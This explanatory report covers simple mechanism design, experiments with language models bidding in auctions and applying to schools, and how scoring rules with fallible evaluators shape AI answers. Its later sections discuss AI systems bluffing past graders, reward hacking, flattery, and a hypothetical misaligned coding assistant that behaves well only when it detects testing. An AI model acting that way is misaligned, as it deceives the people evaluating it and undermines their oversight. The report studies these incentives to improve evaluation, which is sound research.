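Zhang offers a different explanation for why a clock helps. Suppose a bidder values an item at $3.50, bids are whole dollars, and a tie for the highest bid means no sale. Her dominant bid is $4. To compare it with a bid of $7, she has to consider three cases, because the two bids lead to different results when the highest rival bid is $4, $5 or $6. To compare it with a bid of $5, she only has to consider a highest rival bid of $4, when bidding $5 would win the item for more than it is worth to her.

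Any bid other than $4 is worse than the next bid in the direction of $4, and a single case is enough to show it. A bidder who starts anywhere and keeps moving to a better neighbour will end at $4. Zhang calls a mechanism local improvement solvable if every such series of steps ends at a dominant strategy. The definition specifies which strategies are neighbours. Two ranked lists are neighbours if they differ by a swap of two adjacent entries. Swapping the bicycle and the radio in Ann's list matters only if both are still available when her turn comes, and then the honest order is better.

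Sealed second-price auctions and ranked lists both meet this criterion, and people still make mistakes in them. Zhang therefore adds that neighbouring strategies help only if players compare them, and that only some rules draw attention to the comparison. In a clock auction, bidders decide at each price whether to quit now or stay for one more step, which amounts to choosing between two neighbouring bids, whereas in a sealed auction they just submit a single number. In Li's experiment, the most common mistake in ranked lists was to swap the two largest prizes. Subjects who did this were one step away from the dominant strategy, but submitting a list apparently didn't prompt them to check that step.

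This account fits the results for the passive clock, which draws attention to neighbouring bids without changing the game. But those results were known when Zhang wrote the paper, and the experiment it proposes has not yet been run. Zhang also collected other experiments and found that both obviousness and local comparison seem to help, though how much varies a lot between settings. In some settings, better play didn't lead to better outcomes.

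One example shows how far the theories can disagree. Ann and Ben each pick a number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number plus 20 times the other's. Ann should pick 10, since raising her number by one always earns her one more. But 10 is not obviously dominant, because it earns her only 10 if Ben picks 0, while picking 0 could earn her 200 if Ben picks 10. Zhang proves that no OSP mechanism can reproduce the outcomes of this game. If each player instead received their own number plus the other's, an OSP version would exist, although Ann's decision would be the same.

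The second example is a sudoku with one solution, where the correct grid has a payoff of 1 and any other grid has a payoff of 0. Because there is no other player and no chance, the correct grid meets even the SOSP standard, but it is still hard to find. The puzzle isn't local improvement solvable if neighbouring grids differ in one cell, because correcting one of two mistakes leaves the payoff at 0. Li had acknowledged this limit of his definition, noting that every multiple-choice mathematics quiz has an obviously dominant strategy.

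Nagel and Saitto have proposed a measure that ranks strategy-proof mechanisms instead of only classifying them as OSP or not. It counts how much contingent reasoning is left after a player has compared worst and best cases as far as she can. A designer could use it to choose among mechanisms that all fail Li's test. But because the measure starts from the same comparisons as OSP, it has the same difficulty with these examples. Zhang calculates that the number game scores 11, the highest possible complexity, while the sudoku scores 1, which means that it requires no contingent reasoning.

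### Explaining the rules

A designer who can't change the mechanism might instead describe it more clearly. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2023), in *Strategyproofness-exposing Mechanism Descriptions*, looked for descriptions that make it easier to see why honesty is best. For a second-price auction, such a description can tell Ann that her "price to win" is the highest bid by anyone else, and that she gets the item at that price if she bids more. The rules are the same, but Ann can now see that her own bid doesn't affect the price.

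Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, report that this description had no reliable effect on how people bid. The passive clock, which also leaves the rules unchanged, did have an effect. In these two cases, showing people how the auction unfolds worked better than describing it.

### Language models as bidders

Language models make it easy to test many versions of the same rules. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had four models bid in sealed second-price auctions and clock auctions. Each auction had three bidders, whose values were drawn independently from whole-dollar amounts between $0 and $49. In the clock auctions, the price rose in 50-cent steps, and bidders didn't learn when others quit.

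| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed | Average bid minus value, clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models did better with the clock, and errors as large as those in the worst sealed bids, which were $10 to $20 away from the model's value, largely disappeared. The averages understate Claude 3.5 Haiku's errors because its bids that were too high partly offset those that were too low. Its sealed bids were about $2 from its value on average.

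The models bid too low, whereas people usually bid too high. In Kagel and Levin's experiments with second-price auctions, which Shah and colleagues summarize, 67 percent of bids were above the bidder's value, 27 percent were equal to it and 6 percent were below it.

Each model wrote a short plan before bidding, and when a plan named an amount, the model nearly always bid it. The most common plan was to bid slightly below value to leave a profit margin. This makes sense when the winner pays her own bid, but not in a second-price auction. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value in 66 percent of first-price auctions, 68 percent of second-price auctions and 60 percent of third-price auctions. In the third-price auctions, it should have bid above its value.

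GPT-4o seems to have largely ignored the payment rule, which is not the mistake that Li's theory describes. Li's player knows which outcomes each bid can lead to, so she would notice that a bid of $10 can win at $4 in a second-price auction but not in a first-price one. The clock still helped GPT-4o, perhaps because "stay while the price is below your value" is a natural plan even for a bidder who has misunderstood the rules.

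Shah and colleagues compared five language models with people. Few of the human subjects' original bids are available, so they reconstructed the bids from published averages. They measured the average distance between a bid and the theoretically correct bid, as a percentage of the average correct bid. The table shows their results for second-price rules when bidders' values are related, as in Li's experiment.

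| Bidders | Sealed bids | Clock, exits hidden | Clock, exits visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (reconstructed) | 9.3% | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.6% | too few bids | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0% | 1.3% | too few bids |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.4% | no bids | no bids |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.1% | too few bids | too few bids |

People did better in clock auctions when they could see their rivals quit, but GPT-4o bid almost perfectly with or without that information. GPT-5-mini was close to optimal with sealed bids, so it had little room to improve with a clock. It has no clock results because it stated the dominant strategy outright instead of going through the auction price by price. The missing bids show a practical drawback of sequential mechanisms, which work only if players answer every question.

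The same paper tests a sealed auction that the prompt describes as a clock auction, where the bid is the price at which the bidder will quit. This description cut GPT-4o's error from 11.8 to 6.2 percent and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 8.1 to 7.1 percent, but raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 5.0 to 9.3 percent. Shah and colleagues point out that Gemini already bid more accurately than the other two and so had less room to improve. That would explain why Gemini didn't improve, but not why its error nearly doubled.

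### A scoring problem in matching

Zhu and colleagues also had the four older models apply to schools. In each market, deferred acceptance assigned four students to four schools with one place each. The schools' rankings of students contained no cycles, so Ashlagi and Gonczarowski's OSP mechanism could be used. In the ordinary version, each student submitted a ranked list. In the OSP version, one student at a time answered whether a particular school was her favourite among those left, and if she said yes, she got that school immediately. Zhu and colleagues know of no earlier experiment, with people or language models, that used an OSP version of deferred acceptance.

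In the ranked lists, the share of school pairs in the wrong order was 6 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 1 percent for GPT-4o and 3 percent for Gemma. In the OSP version, every model had zero errors by this measure, but that is weak evidence that they made no mistakes. A student who gets a school after one answer has named only one school, so there is no pair to check, and a wrong "no" may not show up in the ranking that the experimenters reconstruct from her answers.

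When Zhu and colleagues checked the individual answers instead, Claude had made 16 mistakes in 194 decisions, Gemma had made 3 in 210, and the other two models had made none. In most of its mistakes, Claude turned down its favourite school. A share of wrong answers can't be compared directly with a share of wrongly ordered pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the OSP version reduced errors. A fairer comparison could use the same measure for both versions, such as how often a student ends up at a worse school than she would have by answering honestly.

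### Prompts that helped and prompts that hurt

The easiest change a designer can make is to add a few sentences to the instructions. Zhu and colleagues tested this on the same four older models, using sealed bids and ranked lists. The table shows average results before and after each addition.

| Added text | Auction: distance of bid from value | Matching: pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
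| Lists the possible outcomes | $3.20 → $1.29 | 4.2% → 1.7% |
| States why honesty is safe | $3.20 → $1.95 | 4.2% → 0.2% |
| Asks for the worst case of each bid | $3.24 → $3.07 | – |
| Asks what others will do | $3.16 → $3.93 | 4.2% → 5.1% |
| Asks what others expect the model to do | $3.16 → $3.87 | 4.2% → 9.1% |
| Asks which school comes next after a rejection | – | 4.2% → 7.8% |
| Tells the model to dislike risk | $3.20 → $4.71 | 4.2% → 18.8% |

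In the short statements about safety, bidders read that their bid decides whether they win but not what they pay, and students read that a rejection only sends them on to their next choice. The auction's list of outcomes also included the point about payment, so the list's success doesn't show that the models needed help with contingent reasoning in particular; they may have needed only that fact.

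Asking for the worst case probably didn't help because these models mostly bid too low. If Ann values the bicycle at $10, the worst outcome of bidding $4, $7 or $10 is that she gains nothing, so considering worst cases can give her a reason not to bid above $10, but not a reason to raise a low bid. The prompt raised the share of plans that mentioned a worst case from 2 to 43 percent, with no detectable overall change in the bids. The safety statement improved bids, although none of the 600 plans repeated its point about payment. A designer therefore can't judge such a prompt by the explanations that the models give.

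Asking the models about the next school after a rejection made their lists worse, especially those of GPT-4o and Gemma. The prompt also asked whether the possibility of rejection should affect the ranking. It shouldn't, but Zhu and colleagues suggest that the question gave the models a reason to look for a clever strategy. This doesn't contradict Pycia and Troyan, who are concerned with how players plan their own later moves, because a student who submits a list has no later moves.

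Some of these effects are less certain than others. The two improvements in the auction are statistically significant when tested individually, but just miss significance after a correction for all twenty prompts that Zhu and colleagues tested. They also miss significance in a stricter test that treats each of the four models as a single observation. The damage from asking what others expect isn't significant in the auctions.

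The "price to win" description had no detectable effect on the four models' bids, which matches the result for people.

### Stronger models

The four models date from 2024 and early 2025. Zhu and colleagues chose them because they could follow the rules but still made enough errors to study. An appendix reports on the newer GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the ordinary description of the sealed auction, these models' bids differed from their values by 3 cents on average. Many of their plans contained a formal argument that bidding one's value is dominant. That argument was the main content of 55 percent of GPT-5's plans, but of almost none of the older models' plans. The prompts that had helped the older models had almost no errors left to correct.

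However, a change of wording could still cause large errors. The "price to win" description was designed to make honesty look safe, but it led two capable models to bid further from their true values. Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding its exact value to an average error of $8.70. In many of its plans, it mistook the rules for those of a first-price auction and correctly derived the best bid for that auction, which is two thirds of a bidder's value when she has two rivals. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

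Wording also affected how models played the clock auction. Claude Sonnet 5 quit at prices that differed from its value by an average of $0.49 under one description of how bidders' values arise and $2.12 under another. If a model already bids its exact value in an ordinary sealed-bid auction, a clock can't reduce its error and may add some.

### Whether confused players bring in more

These experiments also bear on Li and Dworczak's argument that designers can gain from confusion, because they suggest that the same confusing mechanism can raise or lower revenue depending on who plays it. For players without contingent reasoning, a sealed second-price auction is complex, while a clock auction that carries out the same rule is simple. With human bidders, the seller seems to earn more from the sealed auction. Kagel and Levin's subjects mostly bid above their values, and closing prices in Li's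 sealed variant were systematically higher than predicted. With GPT-4o or Gemma as bidders, the seller would earn less from the sealed auction, because these models bid too low.

Li's experiment and the two studies of language models do not yet test Li and Dworczak's results, which compare a complex mechanism with the best simple one. For a seller, the best simple mechanism may be a clock auction with a well-chosen minimum price. None of the three studies makes that comparison. They also don't include jump bids or anything like the trading platform with its extra offer, so they don't show how often confused players would choose what suits the designer.

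Shah and colleagues propose language models as a cheap way to screen new mechanisms before testing them on people. Their experiments with GPT-4o cost less than $400, compared with about $15,000 for a similar study with human subjects. They found that the auctions that are harder for people are largely also harder for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but that the models' errors differ from people's in size and direction. A seller's revenue depends on both, so these models would be poor substitutes for people in a test of whether confusing bidders raises revenue.

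If the players are language models, their errors are the ones that matter. Strong models rarely make mistakes in ordinary second-price auctions, but this is little evidence of how they would play complex mechanisms such as the trading platform, where some players have no dominant strategy. GPT-5-mini still made large errors when bidders had only noisy estimates of an item's value, which was the same for all of them.

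## Scoring a single AI answer when the evaluator can miss errors

In the experiments with auctions and matching markets, a computer applied the rules correctly and only the players made mistakes. When a developer rewards an AI system for its answers, the scoring can also be wrong. A human evaluator may accept a false answer because it reads well, or because checking every claim would take too long.

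The developer is the designer, who writes the scoring rule and wants correct answers. The AI system is the only player. Its type is what it knows, which in the simplest case means whether it knows the right answer. Its actions are the replies it could give, including "I don't know", and its payoff is the score. The evaluator is not a player because she has nothing to choose here; how she should decide what to check is a separate problem. She sometimes marks answers wrongly, and her mistakes work like chance moves in the game.

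The theory of simple mechanisms is about limited players who face rules that work as written. Here the player is an AI system that may reason very well, but the rules are unreliable because the evaluator can miss errors. Making the best choice obvious to the system doesn't help the evaluator catch more of them. Li's test is still useful for working out which scores would make honesty the best choice whatever the evaluator's checks find. No published work appears to apply the test to this kind of scoring, so the derivation and example below are original reasoning from the definitions.

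### What it takes for honesty to be obvious

Suppose the system replies once and the evaluator's randomly drawn checks then determine the score. Li treats chance like another player, so an honest reply is obviously dominant only if its lowest possible score is at least as high as the highest possible score of any other reply. If a dishonest reply can earn the maximum score on even one draw of the checks, the honest reply must therefore earn the maximum on every draw to be obviously dominant.

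The test counts every possible draw regardless of its probability, so it doesn't matter how rarely the evaluator misses an error. Harsher penalties for the errors she catches don't help either, because they lower only a false answer's worst score, and the test uses its best score.

This condition is hard to meet for both types. A system that doesn't know the answer can be honest only by saying "I don't know", so that response would have to score as high as a correct answer. A system that knows the answer needs an evaluator who never rejects a correct answer, because even one possible rejection would bring its worst score below *M*.

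The closest published result, in *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (2018), concerns a designer whose checks may fail to catch a lie. According to the paper, such a designer can implement any choice rule with an OSP mechanism by using either very large fines or a number of checks proportional to the number of players. Fines alone would not work for a player who considers each random draw separately, because a liar's best draw is one where nobody catches the lie. The result therefore seems to require that players average over the chance of being caught.

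### An example with abstention

Suppose an AI system knows the answer to a question with probability 0.8. A correct answer scores 1. A wrong answer scores 0 if a check catches the error, which happens with probability 0.5, and 1 otherwise. Saying "I don't know" scores *a*, which the developer sets between 0 and 1. If the system doesn't know the answer, it has no chance of guessing it, so any answer it gives is a bluff. The developer gains 1 from a correct answer, loses 2 from an uncaught error, and gets 0 otherwise.

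| Score for abstaining | System that doesn't know | System that knows | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0 | bluffing is obviously dominant | answering correctly is obviously dominant | 0.6 |
| *a* between 0 and 1 | no obviously dominant choice | answering correctly is obviously dominant | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| *a* = 1 | abstaining is obviously dominant | answering correctly and abstaining tie | 0.8 if it answers, 0 if it abstains |

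At *a* = 0, the worst score for a bluff is 0, which is also the best score for abstaining. A system that doesn't know the answer therefore bluffs, and the evaluator misses half of its bluffs. The developer expects 0.8 from correct answers and loses 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.2 from uncaught errors, which leaves 0.6.

When *a* is between 0 and 1, a bluff can score less or more than abstaining, so a player who can only compare worst cases with best cases can't choose between them. The developer gets 0.8 if a system that doesn't know the answer abstains, and 0.6 if it bluffs. A system that knows the answer can choose easily, because a correct answer always scores 1.

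The developer could remove the confusion by announcing, before the system replies, whether the check will catch an error on that question. But a system that didn't know the answer would then bluff whenever the check would miss an error, and the developer would be back at 0.6.

### The tie at the top score

At *a* = 1, an ignorant system has an obvious reason to abstain, but a system that knows the answer gains nothing by giving it. Li and Dworczak let the designer decide what an indifferent player does, reasoning that she can recommend a strategy and the player has no reason to refuse. On that assumption, *a* = 1 is a simple rule that gives the developer 0.8. No rule could give her more, since the system knows the answer only 80 percent of the time.

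The tie breaks easily. Suppose the system receives a small penalty for writing any answer, right or wrong, perhaps because its training also favours short replies. If the penalty were always 0.05, the developer could restore the tie by setting *a* to 0.95. But if the penalty is spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 across questions, no single value of *a* works for all of them. At *a* = 1, a system that knows the answer does better by abstaining on practically every question, and the developer gets almost nothing.

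The best simple rule of this form then makes bluffing the obvious choice. It has to penalize abstention slightly, with *a* = −0.1, because the system can now lose that much from a caught bluff. The developer gets 0.6 under this rule. If she sets *a* between 0 and 0.9 instead, a system that knows the answer still has an obvious reason to give it, and she gets 0.6 or 0.8 depending on what an ignorant system does. These middle rules therefore weakly dominate the best simple one: they never give her less and may give her more. They don't strongly dominate it, because a confused system might always bluff.

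So whether the developer should accept some confusion depends on how the system breaks the tie. If it reliably answers when indifferent, *a* = 1 is the best rule and the middle rules only add risk. If answering lowers the system's payoff by a varying amount, the middle rules are at least as good as any simple rule of this form. A bigger problem arises if finding the correct answer takes effort and making one up doesn't. Then even a system that could find the answer has no obviously dominant choice, since an uncaught bluff would leave it better off.

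### A system that averages over the checks

Most of this difficulty disappears if the system weighs the draws by their probability. A bluff scores 0.5 on average, so a system trained to maximize its expected score abstains when it doesn't know the answer and *a* is above 0.5. A system that knows the answer gives it as long as *a* is below 1. If answering takes no effort, any *a* between 0.5 and 1 gives the developer the full 0.8.

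The gap between the two standards grows as the evaluator catches more errors. If the check caught 99 percent of errors, a value of *a* just above 0.01 would be enough for a system that averages, but making abstention obvious would still require *a* = 1. A public coin toss that decided whether to apply a perfect check could narrow the gap, because the toss would count as part of the outcome, like the public draw for the cracked bicycle frame. But nobody can verify in advance how likely a tired evaluator is to overlook a particular mistake, as they could verify the odds of a coin toss.

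The stricter standard protects a developer who doesn't know how many errors her evaluator misses. At *a* = 0.6, bluffing has a lower expected score than abstaining as long as the evaluator misses less than 60 percent of errors. If the questions get harder and the evaluator begins to miss 70 percent, bluffing has the higher expected score. Only *a* = 1 makes abstaining best at every miss rate.

Real systems are often partly confident. Let *p* be the probability that the system's answer is right and *m* the share of errors the evaluator misses. Answering then scores *p* + (1 − *p*)*m* on average, which is more than *a* when

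*p* > (*a* − *m*)/(1 − *m*).

In the example *m* is 0.5, so at *a* = 0.6 the system answers whenever it is more than 20 percent confident, and at *a* = 0.9 only when it is more than 80 percent confident. For the developer, an answer is worth *p* − 2 × 0.5 × (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so she wants the system to answer only when it is more than 50 percent confident. She gets this by setting *a* to 0.75.

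A player who doesn't use probabilities has no obvious choice when its confidence *a* is strictly between 0 and 1, even with a perfect evaluator, because its answer may turn out right or wrong.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Many tests of language models use the rule *a* = 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models state falsehoods confidently. They consider a grader that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. Abstaining is then never the model's best reply, whatever it believes about the right answer, because any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score.

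The argument for guessing under all-or-nothing grading assumes a player who averages over the possible scores. A player who compares only the worst and best cases would reach much the same conclusion, because an answer can never score less than an abstention. The case for guessing is therefore obvious in Li's sense. Once abstaining earns partial credit, the player has to weigh probabilities to choose between guessing and abstaining.

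Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. Four of the ten use language models as graders, which may sometimes mark a bluff as correct. Kalai and colleagues expect that adding separate tests for made-up facts would achieve little while the main benchmarks score a model that always guesses above one that admits uncertainty.

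Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in each question's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the penalties are 1, 3 and 9 points. The paper lists 2 for the 0.75 target, but its formula gives 3. If grading is accurate, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when the model's confidence is above *t*. Some school examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties.

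This is the same incentive as in the example, with *a* = *t* and the scores shifted and rescaled, so the formula above also gives the effect of a grader that misses errors, an effect Kalai and colleagues don't calculate. If the grader misses half of all errors, a target of 75 percent works like a target of 50 percent. To restore the 75 percent target, the developer would have to raise the penalty for a caught error from 3 points to 7. If the grader misses a larger share of errors than *t*, even an answer with no chance of being right is worth giving.

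That calculation assumes that the evaluator misses all kinds of error equally often. But developers often score answers with a reward model, a program trained to predict human ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and how the reward model picks up that preference. A confident bluff is then more likely to be missed than an average error, so a penalty based on the average miss rate would be too small to deter it.

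### Whether a trained system has to recognize its best strategy

Li's theory is about what a player can work out from the rules, but a system in training may never see the rules. It produces answers, an algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, and after many rounds the system may behave as if it had found the best strategy.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, compare this to evolution. Some weeds came to resemble crops because farmers pulled out the ones that looked different, and no weed had to plan the deception. In one of their examples from machine learning, researchers used human ratings to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, and the hand learned only to look as if it was grasping it. In another, researchers tried to limit how fast digital organisms replicated by measuring their rate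 during test periods. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly during the tests and fast otherwise.

For systems that learn this way, expected reward is a better guide than obvious dominance. In the abstention example, training should discourage bluffing once *a* is above 0.5, whether or not the system could explain why, but only if the system has tried abstaining.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) identifies this problem in a common training method. The algorithm samples several replies to the same question and compares each reply's score with the average of the others. Suppose a system that doesn't know the answer bluffs eight times, and the evaluator catches four of the bluffs. Each uncaught bluff scores 1, against an average of 3/7 for the other seven, so the algorithm makes it more likely. Each caught bluff scores 0, against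 an average of 4/7, so the algorithm makes it less likely. Because none of the eight replies abstains, the developer could set *a*, the score for abstaining, to any value without changing what the system learns from them. Training would also favour whatever distinguishes the uncaught bluffs from the caught ones.

Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open language model, to answer short factual questions or say "IDK". Their score is again equivalent to the one in the example, with the required confidence as *a*. They tested the model on the TriviaQA question set at required confidences of 65 and 85 percent. Before training, the model answered 79 percent of the questions even though the prompt stated the required confidence, and 43 percent of its answers were wrong. After training, it answered 28 to 46 percent of them, depending on the version of the method, and 22 to 31 percent of its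 answers were wrong.

Training therefore changed how often the model abstained, but didn't reliably make it good at choosing when to abstain. A model that never answered would score zero, and only one of the four versions averaged above that. Changes meant to improve training, such as comparing eight replies at a time instead of four, gave inconsistent results across three repetitions. Terven and colleagues don't claim that a lack of sampled abstentions caused this.

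An earlier round of their experiments compared the two scoring rules more directly. They trained three models either with a penalty for errors or with a binary reward that gave zero for both errors and abstentions. When they scored all the models with a penalty for errors, those trained with the penalty did better in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question. This supports the claim that models learn to guess when wrong guesses aren't penalized. It is weaker evidence about fallible human evaluators, because the scoring program compared each answer with a list of accepted answers.

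That program instead seemed to reject some correct answers. In a sample of 150 responses, a reviewer confirmed all 64 that the program had marked correct, but judged that 40 it had marked wrong were correct too. The sample was not representative, so these numbers don't give an error rate. But if a program can reject a correct answer, even a system that knows the answer has no obviously dominant reply.

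The best results came from leaving the model unchanged and training a separate selector to decide which of its answers to release. On TriviaQA, the selector released answers to 31 percent of the questions, and 14.5 percent of those answers were wrong. A simpler filter based on the model's confidence released answers to 20 percent of the questions, and 23 percent of those answers were wrong. On a second question set, NQ-Open, the selector still did worse than never answering.

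Obviousness matters more for a system that reads the scoring rule and reasons about it. According to Terven and colleagues, *I-CALM* (2026) has the system do this by stating the payoffs for answering and abstaining in the prompt. Even such a system doesn't need an obvious rule if it can calculate an average and has a reasonable idea of its own confidence and of how often the evaluator misses errors. In Terven and colleagues' study, raising the required confidence stated in the prompt from 65 to 85 percent lowered the share of questions answered by only about two percentage points. The effect was nearly the same in a version whose training reward had ignored the stated requirement.

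All of this assumes that the system pursues the score. Kovařík and colleagues also consider a system with a goal of its own. In their example, a company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and releases it only if it never writes insecure code. The company initially puts the chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it wants to write insecure code once in use, at 50 percent. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code at random in 1 percent of tasks, passing every test would reduce that chance to less than 1 in 20,000. But if it can tell tests from real use, it will behave well in every test, and passing leaves the chance at 50 percent. A better score for honesty during the tests would not change what such a system does afterwards.

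### When the evaluator checks only part of the work

An evaluator can also fail by never looking at some aspect of the work. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) uses this to explain reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores through gaps in its evaluation without doing what the developer wants. The paper adapts a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that workers with several tasks shift effort towards the ones an employer can measure.

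In their model, the quality of an output has *N* dimensions, and the evaluation covers only *K* of them. The system divides a fixed budget of effort among all *N*, with diminishing returns in each. Let *w* be the weight the developer gives a dimension and *r* its weight in the reward. The system behaves as if the dimension's weight were *λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w* if it is covered and (1 − *λ*)*w* if it is not. Here *λ*, between 0 and 1, measures how far the reward drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to any of the developer's goals the system has learned.

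Wang and Huang prove that such a system puts too little effort into the uncovered dimensions. Suppose clear writing and accurate citations are equally important, but the evaluator checks only the writing. Let *w* and *r* both be 1, let *λ* be 0.5, and let quality on each dimension be the square root of the effort spent on it. With 10 units of effort available, the developer wants 5 spent on each dimension, but the system spends 8 on the writing and 2 on the citations. Total quality is then about 5 percent lower than it could be.

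The ratio of the system's weight to the developer's weight also predicts which dimensions will get too much effort. If raters can't tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing but false one, the reward gives too much weight to pleasing the user, and the model predicts flattery. Wang and Huang suggest that developers calculate these ratios before releasing a system, since they can inspect a reward model in ways an employer can't inspect a manager's judgement. Wang and Huang haven't yet tested the predictions.

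Wang and Huang present their assumptions as ones that nobody working on alignment should deny, but compressing quality into fewer numbers isn't enough to produce their result. A single score that always rose and fell with the developer's own objective would cause no distortion. The model rules this out by assuming that the reward leaves some dimensions of quality out entirely. It also assumes that effort on one dimension doesn't improve another. They acknowledge that the distortion is smaller when it does, for example when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

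Wang and Huang's second result concerns systems that use software tools. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that need a separate check, so the number of quality dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly, the share of dimensions the evaluator covers falls towards zero. They conclude that reward hacking must then grow without bound.

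This conclusion doesn't follow from their model. In the table below, every pair of tools interacts and the developer can run only five checks per tool. The weights and square roots are the same as in the example with citations.

| Tools | Quality dimensions | Dimensions checked | Share checked | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 91% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 210 | 100 | 48% | 5.3% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 500 | 10% | 3.5% |

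The loss rises at first and then falls, because the system neglects unchecked dimensions only in favour of checked ones, and it diverts little effort when almost nothing is checked. The loss could keep growing if the developer put more and more reward on the few remaining checks, but the model doesn't assume this. Wang and Huang propose giving the same AI model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring its quality on dimensions that the reward ignores, which could help settle the question.

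## What a human evaluator has to work out

So far, this report has treated the evaluator's mistakes as chance moves with a fixed probability. But a real evaluator chooses what to look up and what to believe, so her error rate depends on how hard her task is. Suppose she is also a player, with a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The standards for simple mechanisms then apply to her choices. No published work appears to use them this way, so the payoff examples below are original reasoning from the definitions.

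### Checking a claim and judging an answer

Suppose an AI system tells the evaluator that a company made a profit last year, and she has the company's accounts in front of her. A verdict that agrees with the accounts earns her 1 for certain and one that contradicts them earns 0, so the right verdict is obviously dominant. She has no later moves to plan, so the task also meets the stricter SOSP standard.

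If she hasn't opened the accounts yet, planning to open them and go by what they show guarantees her 1, the most a guess could bring. This plan is also obviously dominant, though it takes one step of foresight. But suppose the time and effort of opening the accounts reduce her payoff by 0.1. The plan then brings her 0.9 and a lucky guess brings 1, so checking is no longer obviously dominant. The same is true of any reduction, however small.

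Now suppose that only the system has access to the accounts. In a persuasive answer, it describes the company as profitable but doesn't quote last year's result. The evaluator believes that the system tries to win her approval whether or not its answer is true, and that it quotes the accounts whenever they help.

| Last year's result | What such a system writes | Payoff from accepting | Payoff from rejecting |
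|---|---|---|---|
| profit | persuasive answer that quotes the result | 1 | 0 |
| loss | persuasive answer that leaves it out | 0 | 1 |

The answer has no quotation, so it belongs in the second row and she should reject it. To see this, she has to use contingent reasoning: hold the system's habits fixed, work out what it would have written in each case, and compare that with what she is reading. Without this reasoning, she knows only that accepting and rejecting could each be right or wrong.

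She also has to predict the system correctly. Suppose profit and loss are equally likely, and the system leaves out the quotation in a fifth of the profitable cases to be brief. Five in six answers without a quotation then concern loss-making companies, so rejecting such an answer is still the better choice, but it is sometimes wrong. Neither problem arises when she checks the claim against the accounts herself.

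### Failing to think through the other case

Niederle and Vespa (2023), in *Cognitive Limitations*, review experiments on what they call failures of contingent thinking. A person has this problem if she chooses badly on her own but well once the presentation draws her attention to the cases that matter.

In one experiment, a participant and two computers vote on the colour of a ball drawn at random from a jar of seven red balls and three blue ones. The participant wins a prize if the majority is right. One computer always votes red, and the other always votes for the ball's actual colour. The participant's vote matters only if the computers disagree, which happens only when the ball is blue, so she should vote blue.

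About 15 percent of participants did so. When the instructions said their vote would count only if the computers disagreed, the share rose to 54 percent. In a similar experiment, participants saw the computers' votes first, and about three quarters voted correctly when their own vote was decisive. When they went back to voting without that information, only 20 percent voted correctly.

This vote resembles judging the answer that has no quotation, because both require inferring a hidden fact from someone else's known behaviour. Like Zhang's sudoku, the vote has an obviously dominant choice that is hard to find. A vote for blue always wins the prize, since the computers outvote the participant if the ball is red. Likewise, if the evaluator were certain that the system quoted every good result, rejecting the answer would pass Li's test, but she might still accept it. Niederle and Vespa suspect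 that obvious dominance predicts behaviour well when the rules put people in the relevant case, as a clock auction's rules do, and less well when people have to construct that case themselves.

The problem also arises outside voting. In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa (2024) compare standard presentations of several problems with ones that focus people on the cases where their choice matters. They conclude that failures of contingent thinking explain a large part of several classic anomalies, including overbidding in auctions.

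Other participants consider one case and ignore the rest. In another experiment from the review, a buyer offers 20 or 120 for a company that is equally likely to be worth 20 or 120 to its owner, and is worth 50 percent more to her. The owner sells if the offer covers the company's value to him. Offering 120 gains her 60 if the company is worth 120 to him and loses her 90 if it is worth 20. Offering 20 gains her 10 if the company is worth 20 to him and never loses her money. Only about 20 percent of participants made the best offer given their attitude to risk. Those who offered 120 mostly explained their choice by the possible gain. When there were instead two companies, one of each value, and the same offer went to both, the share who chose well more than doubled. An evaluator who considers only how a true answer would read makes a similar mistake.

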